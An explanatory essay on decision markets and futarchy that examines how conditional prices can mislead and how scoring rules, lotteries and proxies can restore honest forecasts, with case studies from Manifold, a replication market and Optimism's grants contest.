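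Someone who took the early price as a forecast of what would happen if they flipped B that day would be hurt by it. Suppose a hospital runs markets on a cancer patient's survival under each treatment. There is a 1% chance that the next scan will show that amputating the left leg is the best treatment; otherwise, amputation would be a terrible mistake. Survival conditional on amputation will trade high, because the surgeons will amputate only after such a scan. A hospital that acted on the price before the scan would almost certainly remove the leg for nothing.

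Some critics reply that the argument relies on somebody else finding out about the coin. Suppose a trader accidentally bids a coin's price up from 40 to 51 cents five minutes before the close, and still thinks its chance of heads is 40%. The trader should sell, because the high price came from the trader's own mistake and is no evidence that anyone has measured the coin. So whoever makes the bid that tips the decision has a reason to bid honestly. Dynomight accepts this for a final bidder who knows that no one will bid afterwards, but worries that everybody would then wait until the last second to trade.

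The reply doesn't apply to Bailey's market, where the rules guaranteed that traders would learn the truth, but it does limit the problem elsewhere. If all traders know the same things and nobody will learn more before the decision, B should trade at 59 cents.

### No payout rule restores honest bids

Dynomight proved that no alternative to the refund-or-a-dollar contract would induce people to bid what they believe. Suppose a trader pays *x*, the market closes at *y*, and the outcome *z* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The market pays the trader *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), and its designer can choose any function *f* that gives the trader *x* back when the closing price is below a threshold *c*.

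The proof compares two people with different beliefs. They agree on the chance that the price will close below *c*, and on how likely each combination of closing price and outcome is if it closes at *c* or higher. They disagree only about how the coin would land if the price closes below *c*. In that case both get a refund, so their disagreement has no effect on what either expects to receive. Both will therefore pay the same amount for the contract, whatever *f* is. Their estimates of the coin's overall chance of heads still differ, and no one can work out from their bids which estimate either of them holds.

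For example, Ann and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that the price will close below 50 cents, and that the coin has a 60% chance of heads if the price closes higher. Ann thinks the coin would land heads 40% of the time in the refunded cases, while Ben thinks it would never land heads in those cases. Ann's overall estimate of the chance of heads is therefore 50% and Ben's is 30%, but an ordinary contract is worth 60 cents to both of them.

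Dynomight's first version assumed only that the two people expected the same average outcome when the bets counted. A reader pointed out that this wasn't enough, because the payment might depend non-linearly on the outcome or the closing price. The corrected version assumes they agree on the full set of probabilities. The proof also uses a fixed threshold, whereas in Bailey's market B had to beat the moving price of A. Dynomight thinks the same proof works if the threshold varies and the payment depends on it too.

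The theorem depends mainly on the refund, which ensures that traders never win or lose money over what a rejected option would have done. The theorem does not cover a market that sometimes carries out the low-priced option at random and settles those bets instead of refunding them.

The theorem also applies only if traders believe that the closing price is connected with the coin's true chance of heads. If a trader thinks that chance is the same whether the price closes high or low, an ordinary contract is worth exactly that chance, and bidding honestly is also profitable. The theorem is about bids, so it doesn't prove that markets make bad decisions. Bailey's traders bid dishonestly for most of the time the market was open, and the rule still picked the better coin. But the theorem does give reason not to read a price as a forecast of what acting now would do, unless there is some other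 reason to trust it.

### Price, information, decision

Hanson agrees that B's price is far too high and that it would be a mistake to base a decision on a naive reading of it. He regards this as a case of decision selection bias, which arises when someone makes a decision using information that arrived after the market set its price. He advises against making decisions this way.

The remedies he recommends to organisations apply here too: an announced decision time, trading by insiders, and the option to wait. In his 2002 slides, Hanson recommended using only the prices from just before the decision. A post on Overcoming Bias suggests measuring prices over a short, known period and paying traders more for information just before it starts, so that no news arrives during the measurement. For Bailey's market, this would mean ignoring every price from before the reveal.

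Dynomight designed a harder version so that the bias would persist until the market closed. Every day, someone draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes immediately and the operator flips whichever coin costs more. If it is 2, the nature of B is revealed. Otherwise, nothing happens. Nobody knows when the decision will come, and it has an even chance of coming before the reveal.

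Suppose contracts on B cost more than contracts on A until B's nature is revealed. The operator will then flip B every time the market ends before the reveal, and 59% of the time when the reveal comes first, for a total probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795. The probability that the operator flips B and it lands heads is 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.59. A contract on B is therefore worth 0.59 / 0.795, or 74 cents. That is more than A's 60 cents, so the assumption holds, and the operator flips the worse coin whenever the market ends before the reveal.

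Here, unlike in Bailey's version, the rule leads to a bad choice. The loss is only one point because the coins' chances of landing heads are so close. If B had a 45% chance of being the heads coin, it would be worth 0.45 / 0.725, or 62 cents, and the operator would still flip it instead of a coin with a 60% chance of heads.

### Testing the remedies

Under Dynomight's rules, drawing a 1 ends the market at once, so the operator can't announce the decision while trading is still open. If the operator instead announced the 1 and kept the market open for another hour, traders would know that no reveal could come before the flip. B would then fall to 59 cents and A would win. Most councils and boards could manage such a pause, but a government in the middle of a bank run might not.

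Insider trading works if there are insiders. Whoever prepared the coin could buy B until it cost nearly a dollar, or sell it until it cost almost nothing. The prices would then be accurate from the start, and the operator would have an 84% chance of getting heads, no matter how early the draw ended the market. But if the coin came from a sealed box that nobody had opened, no one could trade on the secret. Many facts that affect real decisions are like this, such as the findings of a river survey that hasn't been done yet.

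For a case like the random draw, Hanson proposes opening a new market just before each possible moment of decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. Bets on A and B count only if the operator flips that coin immediately. No news can arrive between the bets and the flip, so these contracts should trade at 60 and 59 cents. If the operator is free to wait for the reveal, waiting should trade at about 84 cents, the highest price of the three. This is better advice than the two original markets could provide, because they didn't include waiting as an option. If a 1 still forces an immediate flip, waiting is worth about 72 cents, halfway between 60 and 84, but when a 1 comes up the operator correctly flips A.

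So the third remedy solves Dynomight's hard case, but it requires many contracts. A 1 or a 2 comes up every fifteen days on average, so traders would have to price about 45 contracts before either happened, and most of those would end in refunds. Few people would bother to trade them. Hanson's 2002 slides describe an automated market maker that always offers a price and caps its sponsor's losses. It would let even a lone trader bet, but the sponsor would have to pay for one every day.

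In January 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed another remedy, a second set of markets in which people bet today on what the conditional prices will be on the day before the decision. Its example assumes a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before a presidential election. Oil raises growth whoever wins, and it also makes a Republican victory more likely. The Democrat would add three points more to GDP than the Republican, with or without oil, but ordinary conditional markets show a gap of only about 1.4 points. By election eve everyone will know whether anyone has struck oil, and the gap in prices will be three points either way, so the second markets show a three-point gap today. According to the blog, facts that nobody knows on election eve could still distort the prices.

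In Bailey's market, the reveal has already happened by the day before the decision. If B's price will be either 100 cents or zero by then, the second market should forecast 59 cents for B and 60 for A, which is the right order. But traders have little reason to push a losing coin's price all the way to zero, because once B is safely below A, all bets on it will be refunded. If B's price got stuck at 40 cents, the second market would forecast 0.59 × 100 + 0.41 × 40, or about 75 cents, and B would rank above A again.

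The proposal does worse with the random draw, because no one knows in advance which day will be the last before the decision. The nearest substitute would be a bet on the closing price. Half the time, B would close at 74 cents with its nature still secret, and the other half it would close at 100 or zero, with an average of 59. The forecast would be about 67 cents, which still puts B above A.

### The bronze bull and the Ford features

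*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calls the coins and similar examples somewhat convoluted, but argues that a market can produce the same bias without an outside reveal. Its main example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, which would do slightly more harm than good. Traders might expect the market to approve the bull only when the economy looks strong, so they would pay more for welfare conditional on approval than on rejection. That higher price would get the bull built.

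As an invented example, suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad, the two are equally likely, and the bull lowers welfare by 1. If traders expect the market to approve the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, expected welfare is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 49 = 89 given approval and 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 given rejection. The bull therefore appears to raise welfare by 29.

The argument's weak point is its assumed probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the higher price decides and approval trades at 89 against 60, the market will approve the bull in good times and bad. Approval is then no evidence of good times, and its price should fall to 74, the average of 99 and 49. Only the belief that rejection would mean a slump can keep the bull ahead. That belief can last because trades on rejection are refunded while the market keeps approving, so nobody loses money on them. A trader with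 enough money could still overturn it by buying rejection contracts, which would be worth 75 on average, from 60 upwards until rejection won. So the bull could survive in a thin market, but it's not the inevitable result that the essay describes.

The essay also offers real-world evidence, which it describes as circumstantial. In the mid-2000s Ford ran an internal market on whether new car features would attract enough customer interest if the company tested them. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that features with low and medium market prices did much worse than those prices implied. The essay suggests that decision selection bias was the cause, because traders may have taken a decision to test a feature as a sign that it had some merit.

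Decision selection bias doesn't explain Ford's prices very well. The bias produces prices that are right for the cases where the condition holds, just as 96 cents is right for a coin B that Bailey actually flips, but Ford's prices were wrong for the features that its records showed as failures. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also learned from Ford that some of the features never reached customers, and that the company may have cancelled those markets instead of settling them at zero. The cancellations alone could have created the apparent optimism.

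### Rock, paper, scissors

Manifold's traders also played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, Tumbles chose a move, sent it privately to a trusted third party and posted a coded version that others could check later. Traders then bet in three markets, one for each move. At 4:20 p.m. Pacific time, the traders played the move with the highest price, and the other two markets refunded their bets. Bets on the chosen move paid out if the traders won the match. Tumbles could also bet, and so could try to mislead the traders, except in the last twelve hours of a round.

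The traders won 4 to 3. A player who chose moves at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is little evidence for futarchy, though some users half-jokingly counted it in futarchy's favour. The match also didn't test what went wrong with the coins. Tumbles had already fixed the move before trading began, and nobody was due to reveal it before the traders' choice became final, so the rules allowed no news to arrive between the price and the decision.

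## The market that chose which experiments to replicate

In November 2021, 162 social scientists spent two weeks betting on whether 41 published experiments would replicate, meaning give the same result if someone repeated them. Replication helps show whether a finding was real or a fluke, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers can check only a few experiments. The closing prices largely determined which of the 41 they would check. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened. The markets on leaders and coins refunded every bet on a rejected option, so nobody lost money by being wrong about it. This market gave no refunds, and every study had some chance of selection.

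### Choosing 26 studies out of 41

The researchers began with social science experiments run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and published in the journal *PNAS* from 2015 to 2018. Forty-four articles met their criteria, and they dropped three whose experiments they couldn't feasibly repeat. They took one statistically significant finding from each of the remaining 41, choosing at random if there were several. They published a plan for repeating each experiment before the forecasting began, so market prices could have little influence on how anyone ran it.

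Every trader received 100 tokens, worth $50 in total. A share in a study normally paid one token if the finding replicated, meaning that a repeat of the study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Traders who expected a replication to fail could sell shares short. Everyone traded with a program that started each price at half a token and adjusted it after every trade. Spending ten tokens on one study raised its price to about 0.55.

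After 4,412 trades, the researchers selected the 12 studies with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest, and drew two more at random from the 17 in between. Traders knew this rule from the start. A correct bet paid one token per share on the 24 studies at the extremes and 8.5 tokens per share on the two randomly drawn studies. Shares in the remaining 15 paid nothing, and traders lost whatever they had spent on them.

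A winning share in the middle group paid 8.5 tokens because each study there had a 2 in 17 chance of being drawn. Suppose a trader thinks that a study in this group has a 60% chance of replicating. A share in it is worth 2/17 × 0.6 × 8.5, or 0.6 tokens, the same as if the study were certain to be repeated and a winning share paid one token. The trader should buy below 0.6 and sell above it. If a winning share in the middle group had paid only one token, the trader's share would have been worth 0.07, and traders would have done best to ignore every study that seemed likely to finish in that group.

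Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, describe the same difficulty on a larger scale. They ran markets for a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which wanted a credibility score for about 3,000 papers but planned to repeat only about 100 of the studies with new experiments. Traders who guessed which studies would be repeated could neglect the rest. If prices influenced which studies were chosen, a trader could also manipulate them to steer the selection towards the studies on which that trader stood to win most. The paper proposes decision markets to solve both problems.

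### What the replications found

The researchers finished the 26 replications in October 2023, with an average of 1,018 participants each, compared with 292 in the original experiments. Ten of the 12 high-priced findings replicated (83%), as did four of the 12 low-priced ones (33%). The average prices in the two groups had been 87 and 30 cents per one-token share, close to the replication rates. Neither of the randomly drawn findings replicated.

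Twelve studies is a small group, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 52% to 98% for the high-priced studies and from 10% to 65% for the low-priced ones. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.51, below the 0.67 or so that the researchers had expected. They call their evidence "suggestive", a label they had chosen in advance for results that pass the usual test of significance but fail a stricter one.

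An unpaid survey did almost as well as the market. Before trading, the participants had given a probability for each finding, and their average answers had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes and 0.90 with the closing prices. The average Brier penalty was 0.188 for the market and 0.202 for the survey, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answering 50% for every study would have scored 0.25. Holzmeister and colleagues conclude that a simple poll may be a good, cheap substitute for a market.

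The experiment is weak evidence that the careful payments mattered, because the researchers didn't run a second market with ordinary refunds for comparison, and bets on only two studies paid at the higher rate. Ordinary prediction markets, where the bets had no influence on which studies researchers repeated, had already done fairly well, predicting 73% of 104 replication outcomes correctly according to Liu and colleagues.

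The definition of success made a large difference too. A reviewer suggested asking whether each new result was significantly different from the original one. By that test, only six of the 12 high-priced findings held up, against nine of the 12 low-priced ones. Small original studies are often so imprecise that almost any new result is compatible with them, so a finding can pass this test even when the replication finds nothing. Nobody had asked the traders to forecast this outcome, but judging the market by it would suggest that findings with higher prices were less likely to replicate.

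The researchers chose the studies with the highest and lowest prices because that gave them the best chance of detecting whether prices predicted replication results. They point out that someone who wanted to correct errors in the literature would replicate the studies with the lowest prices, and someone who wanted to learn the most would replicate those near 50%. Either rule would still need at least one study drawn at random.

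The choice of studies was also unusually free of the hidden causes that distort prices in markets on leaders. Deciding to repeat an experiment doesn't make its finding true or false, and the researchers selected studies only by price and lottery, so they could not act on private knowledge. The question of incentives remained, and theorists had been working on it for a decade.

### Why the highest price cannot simply win

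In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied the obvious rule for a decision market, which is to take whichever option has the best forecast. As Brown and McCormick (2026) summarise the result in *Carroll Mechanisms*, a fully informed trader who doesn't care which option wins may still profit by getting a worse one chosen.

Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the higher forecast chance of success. It pays each trader for improving the Brier score of the previous forecast, but only on the product that it launches. The market forecast is 70% for product A, which is correct, and 40% for product B, but one trader knows that B's true chance is 60%. If this trader corrects the forecast to 60%, the company launches A and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead raises it to 71%, the company launches B, and the trader's expected reward is the reduction in squared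 error, (0.40 − 0.60)² − (0.71 − 0.60)², or about 0.028. The company's chance of success falls from 70% to 60%.

Nobody has a reason to correct B's forecast fully. A second trader who also knows the truth could bring it back down to 60%, but the company would then launch A and void all bets on B, so the trader would earn nothing. The trader does better to lower B's forecast from 71% to just above 70%, which earns a little money and leaves B in the lead.

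Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the difficulty, because the company still never tries the rejected option. The result is more troubling because it assumes traders care only about their payments, so even neutral traders have a motive to mislead.

### Dividing by the probability

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Michael Ruberry and Victor Shnayder published a remedy in 2011 and developed it further in 2014. The decision-maker uses the forecasts to assign each option a probability above zero, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The forecaster's score on the chosen option is divided by that option's probability.

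The mathematics is short. Let option *i* have probability *p* of being chosen, and let *S* be the expected score that a proper scoring rule would give the forecast for option *i* if the decision-maker were certain to choose it. With probability *p* the forecaster receives a score worth *S*/*p* on average, and otherwise receives nothing for that option. The expected payment is

*p* × (*S* / *p*) = *S*.

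The probability cancels out, so the expected payments for the options add up to the same total as if the decision-maker were going to try them all and score each one with an ordinary proper scoring rule. A forecaster can still change *p* by changing the forecast, but the change in *p* no longer affects the expected payment.

The lottery alone would not keep the flood council's forecaster honest. Suppose the council builds the scheme with the lower expected total 98% of the time and the other one 2% of the time, and applies a plain Brier penalty to the forecast for whichever it builds. A forecaster who truthfully says 10% for the wall and 30% for the meadow expects a penalty of 0.98 × 0.21 + 0.02 × 0.09, or about 0.21. A forecaster who falsely says 50% for the meadow makes the wall the favourite instead of the meadow, and expects a penalty of only 0.98 × 0.09 + 0.02 × 0.25, or about 0.09.

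If the council divides each penalty by the probability of the scheme it builds, the honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 for the meadow and 0.09 for the wall, or 0.30 in total. The liar expects 0.25 + 0.09, or 0.34. The honest forecaster now expects a smaller penalty than the liar, whichever scheme becomes the favourite.

This makes the forecast for the unlikely option a large gamble. Suppose the forecaster pays $100 for each point of penalty and honestly forecasts a 10% chance of a flood if the wall is built. The forecaster would normally pay $81 if the flood came and $1 if it didn't, for an average of $9. When the wall has a 2% chance of being built, these amounts are multiplied by 50. The forecaster pays nothing for the wall forecast 98% of the time. If the council does build the wall, the forecaster pays $4,050 after a flood and $50 otherwise. The average is still $9, because 0.02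 × (0.1 × 4,050 + 0.9 × 50) = 9.

The theorem assumes that forecasters care only about their average payoff, and so treat the two arrangements as equal. Real people may be unwilling to risk $4,050 for an expected difference of a few dollars. The proof also assumes that forecasters have no interest of their own in the decision, and that they consider only the payment for their current report, without planning to mislead later traders and profit from the confusion. They must also believe that the lottery is genuine. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), they needn't know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

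This method would have removed the distortion in the two-coin market. If Bailey had flipped the favourite 98% of the time and scaled the payouts, a contract on coin B would have been worth 59 cents from the start, because the effect of the later reveal on his choice would have cancelled out.

In the fired-chief example, the board had a secret. The 24% chance of a firing is an average over hostile and ordinary boards, so dividing every payout by 0.24 would not correct the misleading price. The method works only if the published probability is the real one, so that nothing the decision-maker privately knows can affect the draw. A board would have to commit to the lottery and give up the right to overrule it, and few boards would accept that.

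### Shares that pay fifty dollars

Scoring rules are awkward for people used to trading, because a trader who makes a forecast worse owes the organiser money, and the organiser has to make sure it can collect. Wang and Pfeiffer turn the scaled score into shares that people can buy. A share in an outcome of one option pays 1/*p* dollars if the decision-maker chooses that option and the outcome occurs. Otherwise it pays nothing, and there are no refunds. They prove that this payoff gives traders the same expected profit as the scaled scoring rule. The replication market, which Pfeiffer also worked on, used this formula to set its payoff of 8.5 tokens.

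In the scoring-rule version, a forecaster whose unlikely option comes up can owe fifty times the normal amount. In the share version, traders can never lose more than they paid, but the organiser may have to pay fifty dollars on every winning share. Wang and Pfeiffer show that no fixed reserve is guaranteed to cover these payouts, because people can buy any number of shares in an option that then wins the lottery.

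The replication market's own settings show how much this can matter. Suppose traders had pushed the price of a middle-group study from its starting point of 0.50 to 0.60, paying the organisers about 22 tokens for about 41 shares. If each share paid one token, a successful replication would cost the organisers about 18 tokens, or $9. At 8.5 tokens a share, it would cost them about 322 tokens, or $161, which a research project with small stakes can afford. If the study had a 2% chance of being selected for replication, the same purchases would cost them about $1,000 after a successful replication.

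Outside insurers could take over some of this risk. An insurer would collect money in advance and pay out if the unlikely option came up, which would let the organiser set a lower chance of a bad choice. Wang and Pfeiffer admit that insurers would probably want a fee.

### Voters who also forecast

Members of most committees usually have a favourite option, so the assumption that forecasters don't care about the decision fails for them. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) proposes a scheme for groups whose members both forecast and vote. One example is a non-profit organisation whose shareholders are voting on a proposal that would affect the climate. Members first bet on how much each project will help or harm outsiders. They then buy votes, at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought. A lottery weighted by the votes and the forecasts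 selects the project.

Because the lottery gives every project some chance, the organisers can divide the forecasting payments by the chosen project's probability of selection. A member therefore can't earn more from a forecast by swaying the vote. Members may still be tempted to give false forecasts to help a favourite project. Monroe and Waggoner reduce this temptation by making the forecasting stakes large compared with what any member could gain from the decision, which makes the forecasts nearly honest. For two projects, they prove that the total benefit approaches the best possible as that benefit grows relative to any one member's interest. They haven't tested the scheme on real voters, and it requires the organisers to know something about how much members value the projects.

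### An adviser with a share in the result

A decision-maker with only one adviser can avoid the lottery by asking for a recommendation and always following it, but it is hard to pay the adviser in a way that encourages good recommendations. Suppose product A has a 60% chance of success and product B has a 5% chance, and the adviser gets a Brier penalty on the forecast for whichever product the company launches. An adviser who recommends A and honestly forecasts 60% expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. One who recommends B and honestly forecasts 5% expects only 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The adviser therefore does better by recommending B, because its outcome is easier to predict.

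The solution is to add a bonus of 1 if the product succeeds. The payment for a forecast *p* is then *y* − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Since *y*² equals *y*, this simplifies to 2*py* − *p*². If the true chance of success is *q*, the expected payment is 2*pq* − *p*². This is highest when *p* equals *q*, and the payment is then *q*² on average. With honest forecasts, the adviser expects 0.36 for recommending A and 0.0025 for recommending B, so the adviser now earns the most by recommending the better product and forecasting its chances accurately.

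Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020) that every rule with both of these properties works in essentially this way. For any given forecast, the adviser's payment must rise linearly with the decision-maker's outcome. They compare this to selling the adviser shares in the project. The company offers small shares at every price from zero to a dollar, and an adviser who believes the product has a 60% chance of success buys all those priced up to 60 cents.

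The line must be straight because any bend in it creates a pair of options where the adviser expects to earn more by recommending the worse one. Suppose a company paid its adviser a bonus for profits above $10 million and nothing extra below that. One product is certain to make $9 million, and another has an even chance of making $16 million or nothing. The first makes more on average, but only the second can earn the bonus, so the adviser will recommend the second. An adviser whose pay is proportional to profit would recommend the first.

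This aligns the adviser with the decision-maker, but the adviser now makes a recommendation, which the factual-only rule forbids, and has a financial interest in one measure of success. The decision-maker gets an honest forecast for the recommended option but no reliable forecast for any other. If half the flood council cared about total cost and the other half about whether any home floods, an adviser paid according to total cost would give the second half nothing to base a decision on. Both halves could use an honest forecast for each scheme.

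The method also doesn't extend easily to several advisers. Othman and Sandholm had already observed that giving a single expert part of the decision-maker's reward aligns their interests. But according to Wang and Pfeiffer's *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), how to pay several experts who give conflicting advice is still an open question.

### The cost of sometimes choosing the worse option

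A group that wants honest forecasts from many people for every option has to use the lottery. For the flood council, the wall's expected total cost is $3 million higher than the meadow's, so each percentage point of probability it gives the wall costs $30,000 on average. Lowering that probability saves the town money but raises the stakes for the forecasters.

| Chance of building the wall | Expected cost to the town | Payments on the wall forecast multiplied by | Penalty after a flood, normally $81 |
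|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300,000 | 10 | $810 |
| 2% | $60,000 | 50 | $4,050 |
| 0.1% | $3,000 | 1,000 | $81,000 |

At 0.1%, the town gives up almost nothing, but the forecaster's whole incentive to be honest about the wall depends on an event that happens once in a thousand decisions. The forecaster also has to be able to pay $81,000 if it does. Lowering the base stake to a few cents would make the penalty affordable, but the expected reward for studying the wall would then be too small to interest anyone.

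The average cost also leaves out what the council would face on the rare occasion when the lottery picked the wall. It would have to tell residents that it had spent more on a scheme its own forecasts ranked second, in order to keep future forecasts honest. Councillors might well announce the lottery and then ignore the result. If forecasters suspected this, they would no longer expect anyone to check their forecasts for the wall, and would lose the incentive to make them honest.

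The replication project hardly faced this problem. Checking a randomly drawn study cost about as much as checking any other and produced a useful result, and the researchers already wanted to repeat some studies that traders expected to fail. The lottery suits decisions like this, where there are many small choices and a poor one does little harm, as when a company tests versions of a web page. It suits large, irreversible, one-off choices much less well, and governments often want advice on those.

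### Forecasting a stand-in

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) look for a way to get honest forecasts without a lottery. They propose scoring forecasters on a proxy, which is something the decision-maker will see whatever it decides. Suppose the flood council has commissioned a surveyor's report on each scheme and keeps the reports sealed. Forecasters bet on the reports' contents. The council then opens the reports, pays the forecasters, combines the forecasts with the reports, and builds whichever scheme looks better. No forecaster's payment depends on the choice, so the council needn't randomise it.

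In the paper's main model, each option will either succeed or fail, and everyone has a private clue that is right two times out of three. If an option starts with even odds, a forecaster whose clue points to success should believe it has a 2/3 chance of succeeding. The chance that the decision-maker's clue also points to success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9. The forecaster reports this chance as 56%, and a decision-maker who knows how reliable the clues are can work back to the forecaster's 67% estimate of success.

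The reward for this forecast is much smaller. Under a Brier score, moving from 50% to an honest 67% on the real outcome improves the expected score by (1/6)², or about 0.028. Moving from 50% to 56% on the proxy improves it by (1/18)², or about 0.003, a ninth as much. The decision-maker would have to pay nine times as much to create the same incentive.

Wang and Pfeiffer tested the model with three simulated forecasters and two options. After about five million rounds of learning, the simulated decision-maker chose as well as a statistical model that had all three forecasters' clues. They have not tried it with people and suggest laboratory experiments as a next step.

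They also offer two variants for a decision-maker who has no clue of their own. In the first, the decision-maker recruits an adviser, pays them a share of the result, and asks the other forecasters to predict the adviser's clue. In the second, the decision-maker asks two people for their clues and rewards them for agreeing, but uses their answers to earlier, similar questions to penalize blind agreement. The first fails if the adviser colludes with the forecasters, and the second fails if the two people collude with each other or with the forecasters.

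All three versions assume that the clues are independent and differ only by chance. If the surveyor has overlooked an old mine beneath the meadow, a forecaster who knows about the mine will lose money by taking it into account, because the payment depends on what the surveyor wrote. The council would then receive forecasts that accurately predict the surveyor's report, including its mistake. Under the lottery, the same forecaster would have a reason to report the danger, since the council might build the meadow and the flood damage would settle the bet.

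## Optimism's contest between a market and a grants council

In early 2025 the blockchain network Optimism tested a market against its elected Grants Council, the expert committee that usually picks which projects receive grants. The market and the council each chose five projects from the same list of 22 for grants of 100,000 OP, the network's own token, and Optimism then compared how their choices did. The community gives these grants to financial projects that bring money onto the Superchain, the family of linked networks that includes Optimism.

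The measure of success was the increase in each project's total value locked, the dollar value of its deposits on the Superchain, over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June.

### Betting with play tokens

The company Butter built the markets. Its slides, *futarchy today* (2024), state that such markets estimate the probability of a desirable outcome given that the decision is made, which is the observational reading. Optimism's forecasters estimated how much each project's deposits would rise if it received 100,000 OP.

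Newcomers got 50 play tokens, and people who had taken part in Optimism's governance got more. As Optimism explained before the launch, forecasters bought a project's UP tokens if they thought its deposits would rise by more than the current estimate, and its DOWN tokens if they thought the estimate was too high. The two prices always added up to one. Every project's estimate started at $50 million, and the five projects with the highest average prices over the final 24 hours won grants.

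Nobody could lose money, but Optimism paid prizes to the 30 most successful forecasters. *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) lists 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 OP for the top three and 241 OP for fourth place. Forecasters below thirtieth place earned the same whether they had forecast carefully or lost every token. Unlike a proper scoring rule, prizes like these encourage forecasters to bet on long shots rather than give honest estimates.

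### The two lists

Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025) reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten of the forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

| Rank | Market's choice and forecast rise | Council's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool, $59 million | Extra Finance |
| 2 | SuperForm, $48 million | Rocket Pool |
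| 3 | Balancer & Beets, $47 million | SuperForm |
| 4 | Avantis, $44 million | Gyroscope |
| 5 | Polynomial, $41.2 million | Reservoir |
| 6 | Silo, $41.2 million | Balancer & Beets |

The two lists of five share Rocket Pool and SuperForm. That is weak evidence of agreement, since two random picks of five from the 22 projects would share at least two about 31% of the time. The longer rankings agree better, with seven projects in both top tens, though Optimism counts six. An overlap of seven or more would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

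Over 84 days, deposits in the market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind Reservoir. If one council member had scored either project slightly differently, the market's lead would have mostly disappeared. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst on either list. Optimism concludes that the market chose at least as well as the council, but warns against reading much into the result because the two lists differed by only three projects each.

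The market's five forecasts add up to about $239 million, far above the actual gain, which a council member who replied to the findings put at about $31 million. The market's favourite, Rocket Pool, which the council also picked, ended with no Superchain deposits. Although the rule for settling the bets was clear, forecasters seem to have confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself, which counted, with deposits of its token in other projects, which didn't.

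Optimism suggests several causes for the high forecasts. Inflated bets cost nothing, the $50 million starting point may have anchored people's estimates, and some forecasters may have been trying to win a grant for a favourite project. Refunds can also push prices above true values, as in the two-coin market. An error that affected every project equally would not change which five ranked highest, but it would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to give the grants at all, because $239 million of new deposits is a much better return on 500,000 OP than $31 million.

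### Growth with a grant and growth because of it

The contest asked which projects would grow if they received a grant, but a funder who wants the most growth for its money needs to know how much the grant would add. Suppose a funder can afford one grant and has two applicants:

| Project | Growth with the grant | Growth without it | Added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established lender | $20 million | $19 million | $1 million |
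| New exchange | $6 million | $2 million | $4 million |

A market on growth with the grant would rank the lender first, and total growth would be 20 + 2, or $22 million. Funding the exchange would produce 19 + 6, or $25 million. The forecasts in this example are interventional and exactly right, so hidden information doesn't cause the mistake. The mistake occurs because the market doesn't forecast growth without the grant. Hanson's futarchy always prices both adopting and rejecting a proposal, but Optimism's contest left out the price for rejecting it.

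In the forum thread *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions*, one participant described betting on a project as a whole, without analysing what it would do with the 100,000 OP. Little information about the projects' plans was available when trading began. The participant thought this favoured mature, well-known projects, which may need a grant least.

In a forum reply, Optimism's staff also distinguished the ability to select good projects from the return on each token granted, and compared the first to how investors judge venture capital funds. The comparison doesn't quite work. A venture fund must buy a stake in a company to profit from its growth, so its job is to find companies that will grow anyway, but Optimism benefits from Balancer & Beets' deposits whether or not it gives the project a grant.

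### Ranks five and six

A follow-up in Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* (2025) tried to measure what the market's grants had added, using a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. For example, if a university gives scholarships to everyone with an exam score of 70 or more, students who scored 69 and 70 are probably much alike, so a later gap between them is probably due to the scholarship.

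Polynomial won a grant from the market by finishing fifth at a price of 0.41237, and Silo missed one by finishing sixth at 0.41201. The published figures imply that these prices were forecasts of about $41.2 million each, and that they differed by about $36,000. If projects near the cutoff are otherwise similar, which of them got the money was almost a matter of chance.

One pair is too few to compare, so the analysis used all 22 projects and their deposits from December 2024 to June 2025, a total of 8,514 observations. The initial estimate suggested that the grants raised deposits after three months. After the analysis adjusted for each project's deposit trend before the grants, the estimated effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

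The earlier trend matters because growth usually continues for a while. Suppose a project's deposits rise by $1 million a week both before its grant and for the twelve weeks after it. Comparing deposits before and after the grant credits it with the $12 million increase. Extending the earlier trend predicts the same increase without a grant, which implies that the grant had no effect. A market that is good at spotting growing projects will make the before-and-after comparison more misleading, because the grants will go to the projects with the strongest trends.

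None of this proves that the grants did nothing. Only five projects won grants from the market, and thousands of daily figures don't increase that number, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

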